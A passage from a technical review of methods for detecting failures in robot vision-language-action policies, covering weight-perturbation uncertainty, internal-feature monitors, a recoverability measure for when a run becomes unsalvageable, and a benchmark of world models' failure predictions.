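Another approach is to separate the randomness a policy has learned from epistemic uncertainty, which reflects what it hasn't learned. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes small changes to the VLA's weights and measures how much the resulting actions differ. This resembles the ensembles that did well on simulated roads, but doesn't require training several networks. If the policy has learned both grasps well, small changes to its weights should leave both peaks in place. They may still change which grasp it picks when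 the two are equally likely, though, so comparing single actions could make a harmless choice look like epistemic uncertainty. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) also estimates epistemic uncertainty, for policies that are already trained, and adopts FIPER's window and accuracy measures.

Results in simulation may not carry over to a physical robot. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that reads named features inside the vision-language-action model π0.5. With features from the part of the model that generates actions, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.985 on 165 simulated runs. On the physical robot, the best version reached 0.84, with an uncertainty interval from 0.64 to 1.00. The monitor had at most 14 failures per task to learn from there. The operator had also stopped each failing attempt early, leaving only about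 two seconds of recording after the failure began.

### The step at which a run can no longer be saved

FIPER's detection time starts at the beginning of the run, so it doesn't show whether an alarm came early enough to help. For that, one has to know when the run was lost. Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, define the recoverability of a state s as

ρ(s, k) = the probability that the policy succeeds within k more steps, starting from s.

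A run crosses the failure boundary at the first step where ρ falls below a chosen level, here 0.5.

This definition distinguishes a choice between good actions from a failure, which the other scores do not. When the gripper is above the mug, ρ is high whether the arm goes left or right, so the arm is far from the failure boundary when it chooses. If the gripper then knocks the mug over, ρ drops, even when the policy's uncertainty about its next move is low.

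To estimate ρ, the team restored a simulator to a saved moment in a failed run and let the policy continue from there 16 to 32 times. Suppose 14 of 16 attempts succeed from step 100, 9 from step 110 and 3 from step 120. The estimates are 0.88, 0.56 and 0.19, so the run crossed the boundary between steps 110 and 120. An alarm at step 130 would be too late, unless something other than the policy took over. If the true chance of success is 0.5, an estimate from 16 attempts is off by more than ten percentage points almost half the time.

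Chen and colleagues studied 192 failed runs on tasks such as putting a plug into a socket. They divided each task into four or five phases, such as reaching, grasping, aligning and inserting, and checked which simple signals identified the phase in which the run crossed the boundary.

| Signal | Correct phase | Median distance from the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| First phase that the robot never completed | 78% | 19 steps |
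| Distance to the goal | 46% | 34 steps |
| Number of steps | 41% | 62 steps |
| Always guessing the most common phase | 52% | 41 steps |

Nineteen steps take about two seconds at the robot's rate of ten steps per second. The clock was the worst at finding the moment of failure, even though it did very well at sorting finished runs into successes and failures.

The best signal cannot be used as an alarm as it stands, because it requires exact object positions and gripping forces from the simulator, as well as the phase the robot never completed, which is known only at the end of the run. The current phase is known earlier, at least in the simulator, and on its own it predicted whether ρ was below the chosen level with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.71 for the distance to the goal and 0.63 for the number of steps. The experiment did not include STAC, FIPER or SAFE, so it is unknown how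 often they fire before the crossing.

Chen and colleagues used the phases to retrain the policy, not to monitor it. Retraining raised the success rate from 41% to 72% on real robots with unfamiliar lighting and backgrounds. In the simulator, the crossing came 31 steps later after retraining, which would also give an alarm about three more seconds.

### Whether a learned world model can find the boundary

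A physical robot can't return to a saved moment and try again 16 times, but a policy might be able to do so inside a world model, a network that predicts the next camera images from the robot's actions. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven such models predict failures where they actually occur.

The researchers used an ordinary simulator to find 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes between which a policy's success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points. The scenes in each pair differed only in the position, angle or size of an object. The researchers then tested whether each world model reproduced the change. The best model for each kind of difference identified the scene with the lower success rate in 69% of pairs for position, 59% for angle and 76% for size. When the researchers repeated the original simulations, the corresponding figures were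 between 95% and 100%, so chance variation explains little of the gap.

The models also underestimated the changes in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two models predicted a drop of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement.

World models that predicted overall success well did not always predict where a run would fail. The model that best ranked policies by success rate had a correlation of 0.60 with the simulator on success rates, but only 0.05 on how often each policy failed at each stage. In a task where a robot arranges blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of the simulator's runs and while placing it in 16%. Another world model predicted 6% and 46%.

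An alarm that used one of these models to estimate recoverability would probably miss many sharp drops. Some monitors don't generate images. *ReAP*, for example, predicts the effect of a planned action in a feature space learned from failures. *WorldFailBench* did not test such monitors, and their predictions near a failure boundary need the same check against a simulator.
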